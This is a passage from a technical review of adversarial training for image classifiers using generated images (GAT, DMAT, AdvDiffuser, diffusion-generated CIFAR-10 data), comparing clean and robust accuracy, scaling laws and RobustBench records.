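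The experiment tested whether the attack would still work after adversarial training, and Dunn and colleagues do not report the final classifier's accuracy on clean images or its robustness to PGD. Training on the generated images could still have improved the classifier in some way, even though new ones fooled it. Dunn and colleagues tested only the standard form of adversarial training and acknowledge that a different defence might work.

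### What the latent search costs in clean accuracy

In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021), Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers on images from Song and colleagues' search and also measured the classifiers' clean accuracy.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Accuracy on latent-search images before | Accuracy on latent-search images after |
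|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | 12.8% | 84.5% |
| SVHN | 97.8% | 96.4% | 14.9% | 86.4% |
| CelebA | 98.0% | 96.9% | 16.2% | 85.9% |

These results agree with Dunn and colleagues' finding that adversarial training works against this attack, but the training also raised the error rate on ordinary MNIST digits from 0.5% to 1.8%.

Poursaeed and colleagues suggest that the search degrades its images by requiring two classifiers to label them differently. That explanation does not fit MNIST if they kept Song and colleagues' settings, which gave the second classifier no weight on that dataset. Wrong labels could explain the loss equally well, because the classifier trains on all the images it misclassifies, even those that no longer show the intended digit.

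### Generative Adversarial Training

Poursaeed and colleagues designed Generative Adversarial Training (GAT) to make the classifier robust without this loss. It uses StyleGAN, a GAN that controls coarse and fine features of a picture through separate inputs. A small network converts the latent vector into an intermediate vector, from which StyleGAN computes a set of style numbers for each layer. Each layer also receives random noise, which affects only small details. In a StyleGAN trained on pictures of bedrooms, the styles in the first layers control the camera's viewpoint, those in the middle layers determine the furniture, and those in the last layers set colours and materials.

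GAT changes these inputs to fool the classifier and leaves StyleGAN's weights alone. Let $g(s,n)$ be the picture that StyleGAN makes from styles $s$ and noise $n$, and let $c$ be the class that the classifier considers least likely for the original picture. The attack repeats

$$s\leftarrow s-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_s L(\theta,g(s,n),c)$$

$$n\leftarrow n-\beta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_n L(\theta,g(s,n),c)$$

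until the classifier gets the picture wrong. It can also update the styles or the noise alone. These are PGD steps towards a wrong class, taken on the generator's inputs instead of the pixels and without a projection. The step sizes and the number of steps limit the change. With $\alpha=0.004$, ten steps can move each style number by at most 0.04. Changing only the noise took about four to six steps on average, and changing only the styles took about seven to nine.

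During adversarial training, the attack changes a few neighbouring layers at a time, so some images differ in composition and others in colour or texture. Half the training images are clean and half are adversarial. Poursaeed and colleagues discard any image that takes more than ten steps to fool the classifier, because long searches tend to produce unrealistic ones. This rule may also exclude some hard but realistic examples.

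Three workers chose a class for each of 2,400 pictures with changed styles and 2,400 with changed noise. The majority agreed with the intended label for 98.7% and 99.7% of them, respectively. Workers judged 70.8% and 74.3% of such pictures to be real, compared with 74.7% of unaltered StyleGAN pictures. These labels are much more reliable than those in the MNIST experiments. The check covered scenes, cars and cats from the LSUN photograph collection, but not the face images that Poursaeed and colleagues also used. For faces, the classifier had to predict gender, and earlier work by Gowal and colleagues had avoided coarse style changes because they might alter the label. Poursaeed and colleagues reject this concern, but their check doesn't settle it for faces.

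### Gains in clean accuracy

GAT slightly raised clean accuracy on all three classification datasets. The LSUN classifier, an Inception-v3 network, chose among ten kinds of scene.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Accuracy on GAT images before | Accuracy on GAT images after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN scenes | 88.9% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| CelebA-HQ faces | 95.7% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
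| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 76.4% |

Poursaeed and colleagues also adapted the method to two other tasks, using a generator that draws a scene from a map of its objects. Accuracy at labelling every pixel rose from 67.9% to 69.1%, and average precision at finding objects rose from 39.0% to 40.2%. To test the classifier on images from outside its training data, they trained it to tell cars from cats in LSUN and tested it on ImageNet. GAT raised its accuracy there from 91.4% to 92.0%, about the same gain as on LSUN.

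Each of these gains is small. On CIFAR-10, 0.4 points is 40 of the 10,000 test images, and two training runs of the same network could easily differ by that much. But clean accuracy rose in all six comparisons, so chance is a weak explanation for the whole pattern. PGD-style training lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 points on LSUN and 0.6 on faces, even with a weak attack of at most two steps and a perturbation bound of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale.

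It is less clear that the classifier improved because the images were adversarial. Extra synthetic data can raise accuracy even when it is not adversarial, and the published comparisons for GAT do not include a classifier trained on the same number of ordinary StyleGAN images.

### Robustness to attacks outside the training data

Poursaeed and colleagues then tested the LSUN classifier on four attacks that GAT had not used: PGD, an attack that shifts pixels to nearby positions, one that changes colours, and one that keeps the image close to the original as measured by a neural network's features. They compared GAT with classifiers trained on each of these attacks. AdvProp is a form of PGD training that uses separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images to protect accuracy on clean images. An asterisk marks the attack that each classifier was trained on.

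| Training | Clean | PGD | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 89.5% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| PGD | 81.2% | 56.7%* | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| AdvProp | 89.4% | 57.6%* | 6.0% | 38.5% | 3.5% |
| Spatial | 76.3% | 3.1% | 66.0%* | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7%* | 1.7% |
| Perceptual | 72.4% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1%* |

Most of the classifiers did best against the attack they were trained on and badly against the others. Only GAT and perceptual training gave broad robustness, and GAT's clean accuracy was 17 points higher than perceptual training's.

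Poursaeed and colleagues summarise this with a mean over unseen attacks, which is 42.1% for GAT, 36.5% for perceptual training, 22.7% for AdvProp and 13.0% for PGD training. These means are not directly comparable because each covers a different set of attacks. GAT's mean excludes the GAT images, on which it had trained, while the other means include them. AdvProp's mean includes PGD, on which AdvProp trains, and would be 14.0% without it. On the three attacks that neither GAT nor perceptual training had used, GAT averages 46.5% and perceptual training 43.0%, which reduces GAT's lead from 5.6 points to 3.5. GAT's lead over PGD training shrinks much less, from 29.1 points to 27.7, when the comparison is limited to the spatial, recolouring and perceptual attacks, on which they average 43.0% and 15.3%.

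GAT's 39.4% under PGD is the most surprising figure, because GAT's training never perturbed pixels directly. Two other studies found that training on realistic images gave almost no protection from PGD.

### Realistic images and pixel perturbations

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) explains why the two kinds of adversarial example might need different training. Realistic images make up a tiny part of the space of all possible images, which researchers often picture as a thin surface, or manifold, within that space. Stutz and colleagues argue that PGD usually moves an image off this surface. An attack through a generator's latent space instead moves the image along it, for example by removing the tail of a handwritten 8.

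An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could have appeared in the test set, so Stutz and colleagues regard it as an ordinary generalisation error that the attack finds by searching. Training on such images should therefore raise clean accuracy, as extra examples of difficult digits would.

Training on generated adversarial images need not make the classifier resist PGD. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, $u$ and $v$. In every real image, $v$ is zero and the class depends on whether $u$ is positive. A linear classifier predicts the class from the sign of the score $u+kv$, so it labels every real image correctly for any $k$. With $k=10$, the image $(0.5,\,0)$ has a score of 0.5, but changing $v$ by only −0.06 gives a score of −0.1 and the wrong class. Training on more real images, however difficult, cannot correct $k$, because $k$ has no effect on the score when $v$ is zero.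 Adversarial training with PGD corrects $k$ by supplying images with nonzero $v$.

To test this account, Stutz and colleagues built a dataset called FONTS by randomly shifting, stretching and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, so they knew exactly which images were realistic. When they projected PGD's images back onto the surface, they almost always recovered the original letters, which means the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to it. They also used handwritten characters from EMNIST and images of clothes from Fashion-MNIST, training a separate generator for each class so that an attack could not easily turn one class into another.

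As the number of training images grew from 250 to 40,000, classifiers made fewer errors on ordinary test images and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. With ordinary training, the success rate of PGD attacks hardly changed. Adversarial training with on-manifold images raised accuracy on ordinary test images considerably on FONTS, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and faded on Fashion-MNIST, where the generators imitated real images less well. On both of those datasets, attacking with known transformations such as rotation and stretching, instead of a generator, restored the benefit.

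The MNIST and LSUN results fit this fairly well. Song and colleagues' search often changed the class people saw in an image, and training on its images lowered clean accuracy. GAT's images nearly always kept their class, and training on them raised clean accuracy slightly. The two kinds of adversarial example are less distinct in practice than in theory because real generators only approximate the surface of realistic images.

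### Training on both kinds of image

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, tested the same idea on photographs. They took 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images from ten broad ImageNet classes and trained a StyleGAN on the training images. They then searched for StyleGAN inputs that reproduced each photograph, from both sets, as closely as possible. The copies, which they call On-Manifold ImageNet, all lie exactly on the manifold of images that this StyleGAN can generate.

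Their dual manifold adversarial training (DMAT) attacks each copy in two ways and adds the losses. If $w$ denotes the StyleGAN inputs behind a copy, the loss for one image is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,g(w)+\delta,y)+\max_{\lVert\lambda\rVert_\infty\le\rho}L(\theta,g(w+\lambda),y)$$

The first term perturbs the pixels by up to 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the second perturbs the StyleGAN inputs by up to 0.02. Both attacks take five PGD steps during training, but the second backpropagates through both StyleGAN and the classifier.

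| Training | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | On-manifold attack, 50 steps | Fog | $\ell_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% | 0.03% | 1.70% |
| PGD | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% | 19.76% | 41.98% |
| On-manifold, one step | 80.77% | 0.03% | 20.19% | 11.12% | 2.27% |
| On-manifold, five steps | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% | 22.39% | 5.92% |
| DMAT | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% | 31.78% | 51.36% |

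On-manifold training raised clean accuracy by 3.4 to 6.1 points but left almost no robustness to PGD. PGD training did little against the on-manifold attack. DMAT kept most of the benefit of both. Compared with PGD training, it lost one point of PGD robustness and gained 4.7 points of clean accuracy. The robustness loss was about two points when Lin and colleagues required an image to be classified correctly under each of three pixel attacks.

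DMAT beat PGD training by 12.0 points on the fog attack, which adds adversarially chosen fog, and by 9.4 points on the $\ell_2$ attack. None of these classifiers had trained on either attack. DMAT also led by 1.2 to 8.5 points on five other attacks outside its training data. Combining the two kinds of image therefore helped against attacks other than those used to produce them. However, even the best classifier got nearly three quarters of the images wrong under the on-manifold attack.

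The pattern was similar on the original photographs. DMAT reached 74.72% clean accuracy and 34.63% under PGD, compared with 71.08% and 37.32% for PGD training. Ordinary training reached only 67.21%, but that classifier was trained on StyleGAN's copies. Lin and colleagues give no figure for a classifier trained normally on the photographs themselves, which is what most developers would use, so the gains on real photographs are over a weak baseline.

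Lin and colleagues also added the on-manifold attack to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that explicitly weighs clean accuracy against robustness. On the StyleGAN copies, clean accuracy rose from 69.88% to 73.17%, but robust accuracy under PGD fell from 46.06% to 42.57%, so the extra training images did not remove the trade-off.

GAT's 39.4% under PGD is hard to reconcile with the 0.03% and 0.25% for on-manifold training. One possible reason is that GAT also changes the noise that enters StyleGAN's layers, including the last ones, where it can alter fine detail much as a pixel perturbation does. Lin and colleagues changed only the intermediate inputs. Poursaeed and colleagues may also have used a weaker PGD attack, as they do not give its bound or number of steps alongside the results. They did not use AutoAttack, so their PGD result is weaker evidence than it may appear from the gap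 over other training methods in the same table.

### Training on AdvDiffuser's images

Chen and colleagues found that training on AdvDiffuser images caused a large loss in clean accuracy. Under the on-manifold account, one might have expected a gain, because AdvDiffuser's diffusion model produces more realistic pictures than the early GANs. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on AdvDiffuser images edited from real pictures, on images made from noise, or on both, and compared them with a published classifier trained on $\ell_2$ perturbations. Ordinary training of the same network gave 94.7% clean accuracy.

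| Test | Edited images | Images from noise | Both | $\ell_2$ perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.8% | 61.2% | 67.0% | 90.2% |
| $\ell_\infty$ attack, bound 8 | 8.0% | 22.8% | 12.3% | 33.4% |
| $\ell_2$ attack, bound 1 | 7.8% | 25.4% | 13.6% | 38.6% |
| JPEG attack | 3.0% | 17.6% | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| Recolouring | 39.0% | 34.4% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Perceptual | 35.6% | 30.2% | 30.6% | 0.0% |
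| Spatial | 1.5% | 6.8% | 2.4% | 0.4% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that their classifiers gained some robustness to every attack without training on any of them. Training on the images from noise gave the best average accuracy over the six attacks, 22.9% compared with 19.5% for $\ell_2$ training. All of that advantage comes from the perceptual attack, which reduced the $\ell_2$-trained classifier's accuracy to zero. Without that attack, $\ell_2$ training has the higher average, 23.4% to 21.4%. The classifier trained on images from noise also got 39% of ordinary test images wrong, which would be too many for most uses, even in return for resisting about a fifth of the attacks.

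The on-manifold account could still be right despite the loss, because some of these images may not be realistic pictures of their intended classes. Chen and colleagues don't report having people check the training labels. In Kollovieh and colleagues' human study of a similar attack, people agreed with the intended label far more often for edited images than for images made from noise. AdvDiffuser's edited images also reduced clean accuracy less than its images from noise did. AdvDiffuser applies PGD steps to the image throughout sampling, and some of that pixel perturbation may survive in the finished image. This would help explain why training on its images from noise gave 22.8% robustness to the $\ell_\infty$ attack, while training on Lin and colleagues' on-manifold images gave almost none.

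In their experiments, Kollovieh and colleagues use the diffusion model to generate a cleaned-up version of each incoming image before classifying it, instead of training the classifier on their adversarial images.

### Trials since 2025

The clearest recent gain from training on adversarial images made by diffusion models is in detectors that tell AI-generated images from real ones. In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) kept Stable Diffusion and its prompt fixed and changed only the starting noise. They used the detector's gradients to adjust the noise for up to 100 steps, until the detector classified the image as real. Many attacks needed only about ten steps. They collected six successful images for each of 1,000 ImageNet classes and fine-tuned the detector on these 6,000 images plus the original training data.

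The label "fake" is always correct, as in other attacks on such detectors. Fine-tuning on the adversarial images raised average accuracy on GenImage, a benchmark with pictures from several generators, from 79.19% to 94.63%. Training on pixel perturbations helped less. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the original detector relied on patterns tied to the starting noise, which do not carry over to other generators, and that the adversarial images made these patterns useless as a shortcut.

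This is a large gain from a small, fixed set of images, and it fits the on-manifold account well. But the benchmark contains ordinary generated pictures, so the gain is in generalisation. It does not show whether a new search through the starting noise would fool the retrained detector as easily as before, a test that Dunn and colleagues' classifier kept failing.

Other recent work generates difficult images without requiring the classifier to get them wrong. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, train classifiers entirely on generated images. Whenever accuracy on a set of real images stops improving, they generate a new batch and add it to the pool. At each denoising step, they steer the diffusion model towards pictures that would leave the current classifier more uncertain, as measured by the entropy

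$$H=-\sum_c p_f(c\mid x)\log p_f(c\mid x)$$

Like the 30 rounds on MNIST, the loop adds new images aimed at the latest classifier to a growing pool, but its entropy guidance favours borderline images over confident mistakes. If a classifier gives two classes 50% each, the entropy is 0.69. If it gives the wrong class 99% and the right one 1%, the entropy is only 0.06, although this would be a far more successful attack.

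On ImageNet, the method achieved better accuracy than earlier work with one eighth as many generated images and 30% fewer training iterations. It also beat training on real data by up to 15% on two collections of drawings, sketches and other unusual renderings of ImageNet classes. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues measured gains in clean accuracy and in generalisation to unfamiliar images, but they were not trying to make the classifier resist attacks. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) were not trying to do so either in *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*. They generated variants of only the 30% to 40% of training images that a classifier learns late, and raised accuracy by up to 2.8%.

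Research on robustness has mostly used diffusion models in other ways. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) improved adversarial training by making the classifier's internal features resemble those of a diffusion model, in addition to using ordinary synthetic images. Some diffusion attacks would suit on-manifold training. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe one that applies PGD to Stable Diffusion's latents while keeping them close to the surface of realistic images, but they report gains in transfer between classifiers, not in defence.

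The closest evidence for medical images comes from perturbations. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* retrained Inception-v3 classifiers over five rounds on universal perturbations, which are single patterns that each fool the classifier on many images. Retraining did not reduce test accuracy, but its benefit depended heavily on the type of image. For retinal scans, the share of images that fooled the classifier fell from 70.2% to 13.1%, although the classifier still misclassified about 40% of the healthy scans as diseased. For chest X-rays, the share fell from 81.7% to 46.7%, and by the fifth round the classifier labelled most attacked X-rays as normal. For skin lesions, retraining made little difference. Whole generated images could have different effects, but there appears to be no comparable trial of them on medical scans or driving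 scenes.

Neither Beerens and colleagues nor Kollovieh and colleagues tested their proposals for adversarial training on generated images. To test them convincingly, researchers would need to check a sample of the labels by hand, compare the results with training on the same number of ordinary generated images, and attack the finished classifier anew with a generator that can be retrained.

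## Generating ordinary images and perturbing them during training

The most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers train on ordinary generated images, which PGD makes adversarial during training. PGD computes a new perturbation against the classifier's current weights each time an image appears in a batch. The generator only has to supply many more labelled images than the original dataset contains.

### From generator to training batch

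Rob-GAN applied PGD to both real and generated images in 2019. Two years later, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues) did so on a much larger scale, with generators trained separately from the classifier. Its procedure, which later work has kept with small changes, is as follows.

1. Train a generator on the classifier's own training set, which for CIFAR-10 is 50,000 photographs.
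2. Generate a million or more new images and store them.
3. Give each image a label. Gowal and colleagues' diffusion model took no class as input, so they used the answers of an ordinary classifier with 95.68% clean accuracy. Later studies request a class and keep the intended label.
4. Fill each training batch with real and generated images in a fixed proportion.
5. Run PGD on every image in the batch, update the classifier on the results, and move on to the next batch.

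If $r$ is the weight on real images and $\hat y$ is the label from step 3, the classifier's weights $\theta$ minimise

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+(1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,\hat y)\Big]$$

This is the usual adversarial training objective with two sources of images. In practice, most of these experiments use the TRADES loss for each image:

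$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the classifier's list of class probabilities, KL measures how much two such lists differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to robustness. The attack searches for the perturbation that changes the classifier's output the most, and the label is used only for the clean image.

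### The first large gain

Before this work, the best CIFAR-10 classifier had 57.14% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, or 65.87% when trained with extra real photographs. Those photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection its creators withdrew because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal and colleagues trained the same 70-layer network design on a million images from a diffusion model and reached 63.58%. With 100 million images and five times as much training, they reached 66.10%, slightly more than with the extra photographs.

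They also compared generators, using a smaller 28-layer network and a million images from each.

| Source of extra images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 54.44% |
| Gaussian fit to each class | 117.6 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE, a variational autoencoder | 26.4 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 58.17% |
| Diffusion model | 3.2 | 60.73% |

Gowal and colleagues made the Gaussian images by fitting a bell-shaped distribution to the pixels of each class's 5,000 training images and sampling from it. The resulting pictures are extremely blurry, but adding them to training still improved accuracy by 0.93 points, to 55.37%. Part of this gain may be luck, because 55.37% is the best result from several mixing proportions, and the accuracy of ten networks trained without extra images had a standard deviation of 0.39 points. But every proportion from 50% to 90% real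 images gave some improvement.

StyleGAN2 had a better FID than the diffusion model, but its images helped the classifier less. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to how well the images cover the real distribution. Using Inception network features, they searched for each generated image's nearest neighbour in the training set, the test set and the other generated images. The diffusion model's neighbours were split slightly more evenly among the three.

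### Better diffusion models

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023; a different team from AT-GAN's) changed little except the generator. They used EDM, a newer diffusion model that needs about 20 sampling steps and accepts a class label. With 50 million EDM images, the 70-layer network reached 70.69% robust and 93.25% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.10% and 88.74% for Gowal and colleagues' best network.

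Each new image also helped more. A 28-layer network reached 63.35% with one million new images, while Gowal and colleagues had needed 100 million images to reach 63.38% with the same design. Five repeats of the newer run varied by only 0.12 points.

Wang and colleagues varied image quality by changing the number of sampling steps in the same generator. Five steps gave an FID of 35.5 and a robust accuracy of 57.78%. Ten steps gave 2.5 and 62.81%, and 20 steps gave 1.8 and 63.35%. Using more than 20 steps improved neither figure.

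On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy without extra real data rose from 34.64% to 42.67%. On TinyImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 21.56% to 23.40% with a generator trained only on TinyImageNet's own photographs, and to 31.30% with one trained on ImageNet, the much larger collection from which TinyImageNet was drawn. Most of the larger gain therefore depended on real photographs outside the classifier's training set, although they influenced the classifier only through the generator.

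### Why more images help

Adversarial training on a small dataset leads to robust overfitting, in which the classifier, after a certain point, keeps improving against attacks on its training images but gets worse against attacks on test images. Wang and colleagues trained 28-layer networks with different numbers of generated images for 400 epochs of 50,000 training images each. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at the best epoch and at the last.

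| Generated images | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| none | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, the network peaked at epoch 91. By the end, its robust accuracy was nearly 60 points higher on training images than on test images.

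Fresh perturbations do not stop a large network from memorising its training set, because they all stay within $\varepsilon$ of the same 50,000 photographs, and the network can learn the right answer for each of those small regions. A new image adds a region that the network has not memorised. In Wang and colleagues' largest run, one in five of the images used at each step was real, so over 2,000 epochs the network trained on each photograph about 400 times but on each generated image only 1.6 times on average.

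The table shows little benefit from generating more than half a million images because 400 epochs of training is too short to benefit from more. With 20 million images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the final robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated images, longer training did not help.

### Why the images need not be adversarial

PGD turns any correctly labelled picture into an adversarial example for the current classifier, so the picture doesn't have to be adversarial to begin with. It is more important for the picture to be new, realistic and correctly labelled.

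Gowal and colleagues go further and give a reason to avoid adversarial images at this stage. They prove that, for a classifier with unlimited capacity, training on generated images can match training on the true distribution under three conditions:

- the classifier that assigns the labels is right about every realistic image;
- the generator has some chance of producing every kind of realistic image;
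- the generator never produces an unrealistic image that lies within $\varepsilon$ of a realistic one and gets a different label from it.

An adversarial generator would break the third condition. Suppose it produces a slightly perturbed 3 that the labelling classifier misclassifies as an 8. The training set then contains this image labelled 8 and a nearly identical clean image labelled 3, and no classifier can match both labels while keeping its prediction constant around each image. Gowal and colleagues note that random sampling is unlikely to produce such images unless the generator has been trained to make them. The labels conflict because a classifier assigns them. If the perturbed image kept its intended label, both images would be labelled 3, and the remaining risk would be that the generator had produced something other than a 3.

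Wang and colleagues also selected images in a way that favours easy ones. For their one-million-image sets, they generated five million images, scored them with an ordinary classifier and kept the top 20% in each class. This probably removed most of the wrongly drawn images, but also most of those the classifier misclassified, which are the kind an adversarial generator is meant to produce. For larger sets, they kept every image they generated.

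Generated images can still help when many of their labels are wrong. When Gowal and colleagues labelled them with a classifier that was only 74.47% accurate, the 28-layer network reached 58.15%, compared with 60.73% with good labels and 54.44% without generated images. Those label errors came from a weak classifier, but an adversarial generator's errors would be concentrated on images close to the target's own mistakes, where they could do more harm.

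### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach can go. In 238 training runs, they varied the size of the network from 6 to 316 million weights, the number of generated images from 5 to 100 million, and the images' FID from 1.65 to 35.5. They then fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on attacked test images:

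$$\text{loss}=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{B}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and $B$ also depends on FID. A larger network reduces the first term, and more images reduce the second, though halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Neither change affects the third term.

For Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network, with 100 million images and an FID of 1.65, the three terms of the loss are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56. They convert loss to accuracy with a fitted line, accuracy = 1.26 − 0.75 × loss, which gives about 71%. With unlimited weights and unlimited images of the same quality, only the 0.56 would remain, and accuracy would level off at about 84%. If the generator were also perfect, with an FID of zero, accuracy would level off at about 90%.

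The formula also suggested that the 70-layer network of Wang and colleagues was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same amount, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a smaller network, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images and reached 71.59% robust accuracy. Their best result, 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy, took 500 million training samples, drawn from 300 million different generated images plus some real ones. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7% robust accuracy, more than the previous record.

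That best run used over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. By their estimate, matching human accuracy would take about $10^{30}$, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. This estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates over so many orders of magnitude, using data from one dataset and one family of networks. It is more certain that, at current image quality, a tenfold increase in computation raises accuracy by only a few points, so large gains will have to come from better training methods, network designs or generators.

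### Perturbations that people misread too

The predicted ceiling is below 100% partly because some attacked images no longer show their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members and OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the team members then labelled the originals. The team members were 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals.

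The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had effectively changed the image into one of another class. In the rest, the labellers could not see any class clearly. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% instead of 73.71%.

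The three colleagues who labelled the images would have averaged 90.46% accuracy on the whole attacked test set if they had also correctly labelled all 7,371 images that the network got right. That is very close to the ceiling from the scaling law, but the match may be partly coincidence. The colleagues never saw those 7,371 images, so the figure is a generous estimate, and three people are a small sample. It is harder to dismiss the finding that hundreds of images changed their apparent class.

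This weakens one of the main advantages of perturbation attacks, which is that the label stays correct automatically. At a bound of 8, the label was no longer correct for about 7% of the test set. The problem probably grows as classifiers improve, because a robust network's prediction changes only when the picture changes in ways that also matter to people. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that PGD also creates invalid images during training, which would put some wrong labels even in this kind of training set.

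### Training on a diffusion model's internal features

A diffusion model computes many internal features of an image on the way to predicting its noise. In February 2026, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* introduced a way to use these as well as the finished pictures. During each training update, the frozen diffusion model receives the clean image with a little noise, and the classifier receives the attacked version. A small extra network translates the classifier's features into the diffusion model's format, and the loss becomes

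$$L_{\text{AT}}-\lambda\cos\big(g(h_{\text{attacked}}),\,h_{\text{diffusion}}\big)$$

where $L_{\text{AT}}$ is the adversarial training loss, $g$ is the extra network, the two $h$ are the feature vectors and $\lambda=1.2$. The classifier therefore learns to extract from an attacked image what the diffusion model extracts from the clean one. After training, the classifier runs without either of the other networks.

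| Dataset and classifier | Generated images | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 34-layer network | none | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 28-layer network | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 54.34% | 56.42% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 4 million | 54.88% | 55.53% |

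The ImageNet rows use a bound of 4 instead of 8. Clean accuracy rose in every row, by 0.7 to 4.6 points. Training took about 4% longer on CIFAR-10 and 13% longer on ImageNet. The gains are modest, and on CIFAR-10 they are smaller when the classifier already trains on millions of generated images, possibly because the two methods partly supply the same information. On ImageNet, generated images alone had raised ConvNeXt-B from 49.40% to 54.34%, so the basic procedure also works on full-size photographs.

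Learning to denoise seems to matter for the network that supplies the target features. With a million generated images, robust accuracy was 64.09% with features from a diffusion model, 63.35% with no feature target, and 62.62% with features from a network of the same design that had learned to classify noisy images. Features from three popular self-supervised networks made training collapse.

The same researchers doubt that image quality is the main reason generated images help, since diffusion models tend to produce images that are easier to classify than real ones. The evidence on image quality is mixed. Within one generator, a lower FID was associated with higher robust accuracy, but StyleGAN2's images helped less than those of a diffusion model with a slightly worse FID.

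Diffusion features do not replace adversarial training. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) trained only a small classification layer on top of a frozen diffusion model and reported up to 56% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The same classifier scored 44.38% under one of the attacks in AutoAttack, so its AutoAttack accuracy should have been no higher. The classifier adds random noise to its input, which can make an attack fail by chance. The feature-matching researchers tested another of these classifiers with an attack that averages over the noise, and its accuracy fell from a reported 46.0% to 17.3%.

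### The current records

In April 2026, the network from Bartoldson and colleagues still ranked first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to that network after training, ranked second. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the added operation lowered this to 73.10%, below the original network's score. The five highest-ranked classifiers were all trained on generated images or built on a network that was.

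*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, accepts only classifiers that are deterministic, run no optimisation loop when classifying and generally have non-zero gradients, because defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder. These rules exclude most defences that run a diffusion model on each incoming image.

In the May 2026 copy of the rankings, Wang and colleagues' network still led on CIFAR-100, and a large transformer led on ImageNet with 59.68% at a bound of 4. The 56.42% from diffusion features is only slightly above the 55.82% and 56.14% listed for networks of similar design, so generated images have made much less difference to the records on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

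### Fresh attacks or ready-made adversarial images

Most of the computation in this kind of training goes into PGD. Each step needs a forward pass and a backward pass to the pixels, which take about equally long, so an attack with $K$ steps takes about as long as $2K$ forward passes. Bartoldson and colleagues counted the computation needed for one update with ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss.

| Part of the update | Cost in forward passes |
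|---|---|
| Clean prediction for the attack to compare with | 1 |
| Ten PGD steps | 20 |
| Predictions for the clean and attacked images | 2 |
| Backward pass for both, to update the weights | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

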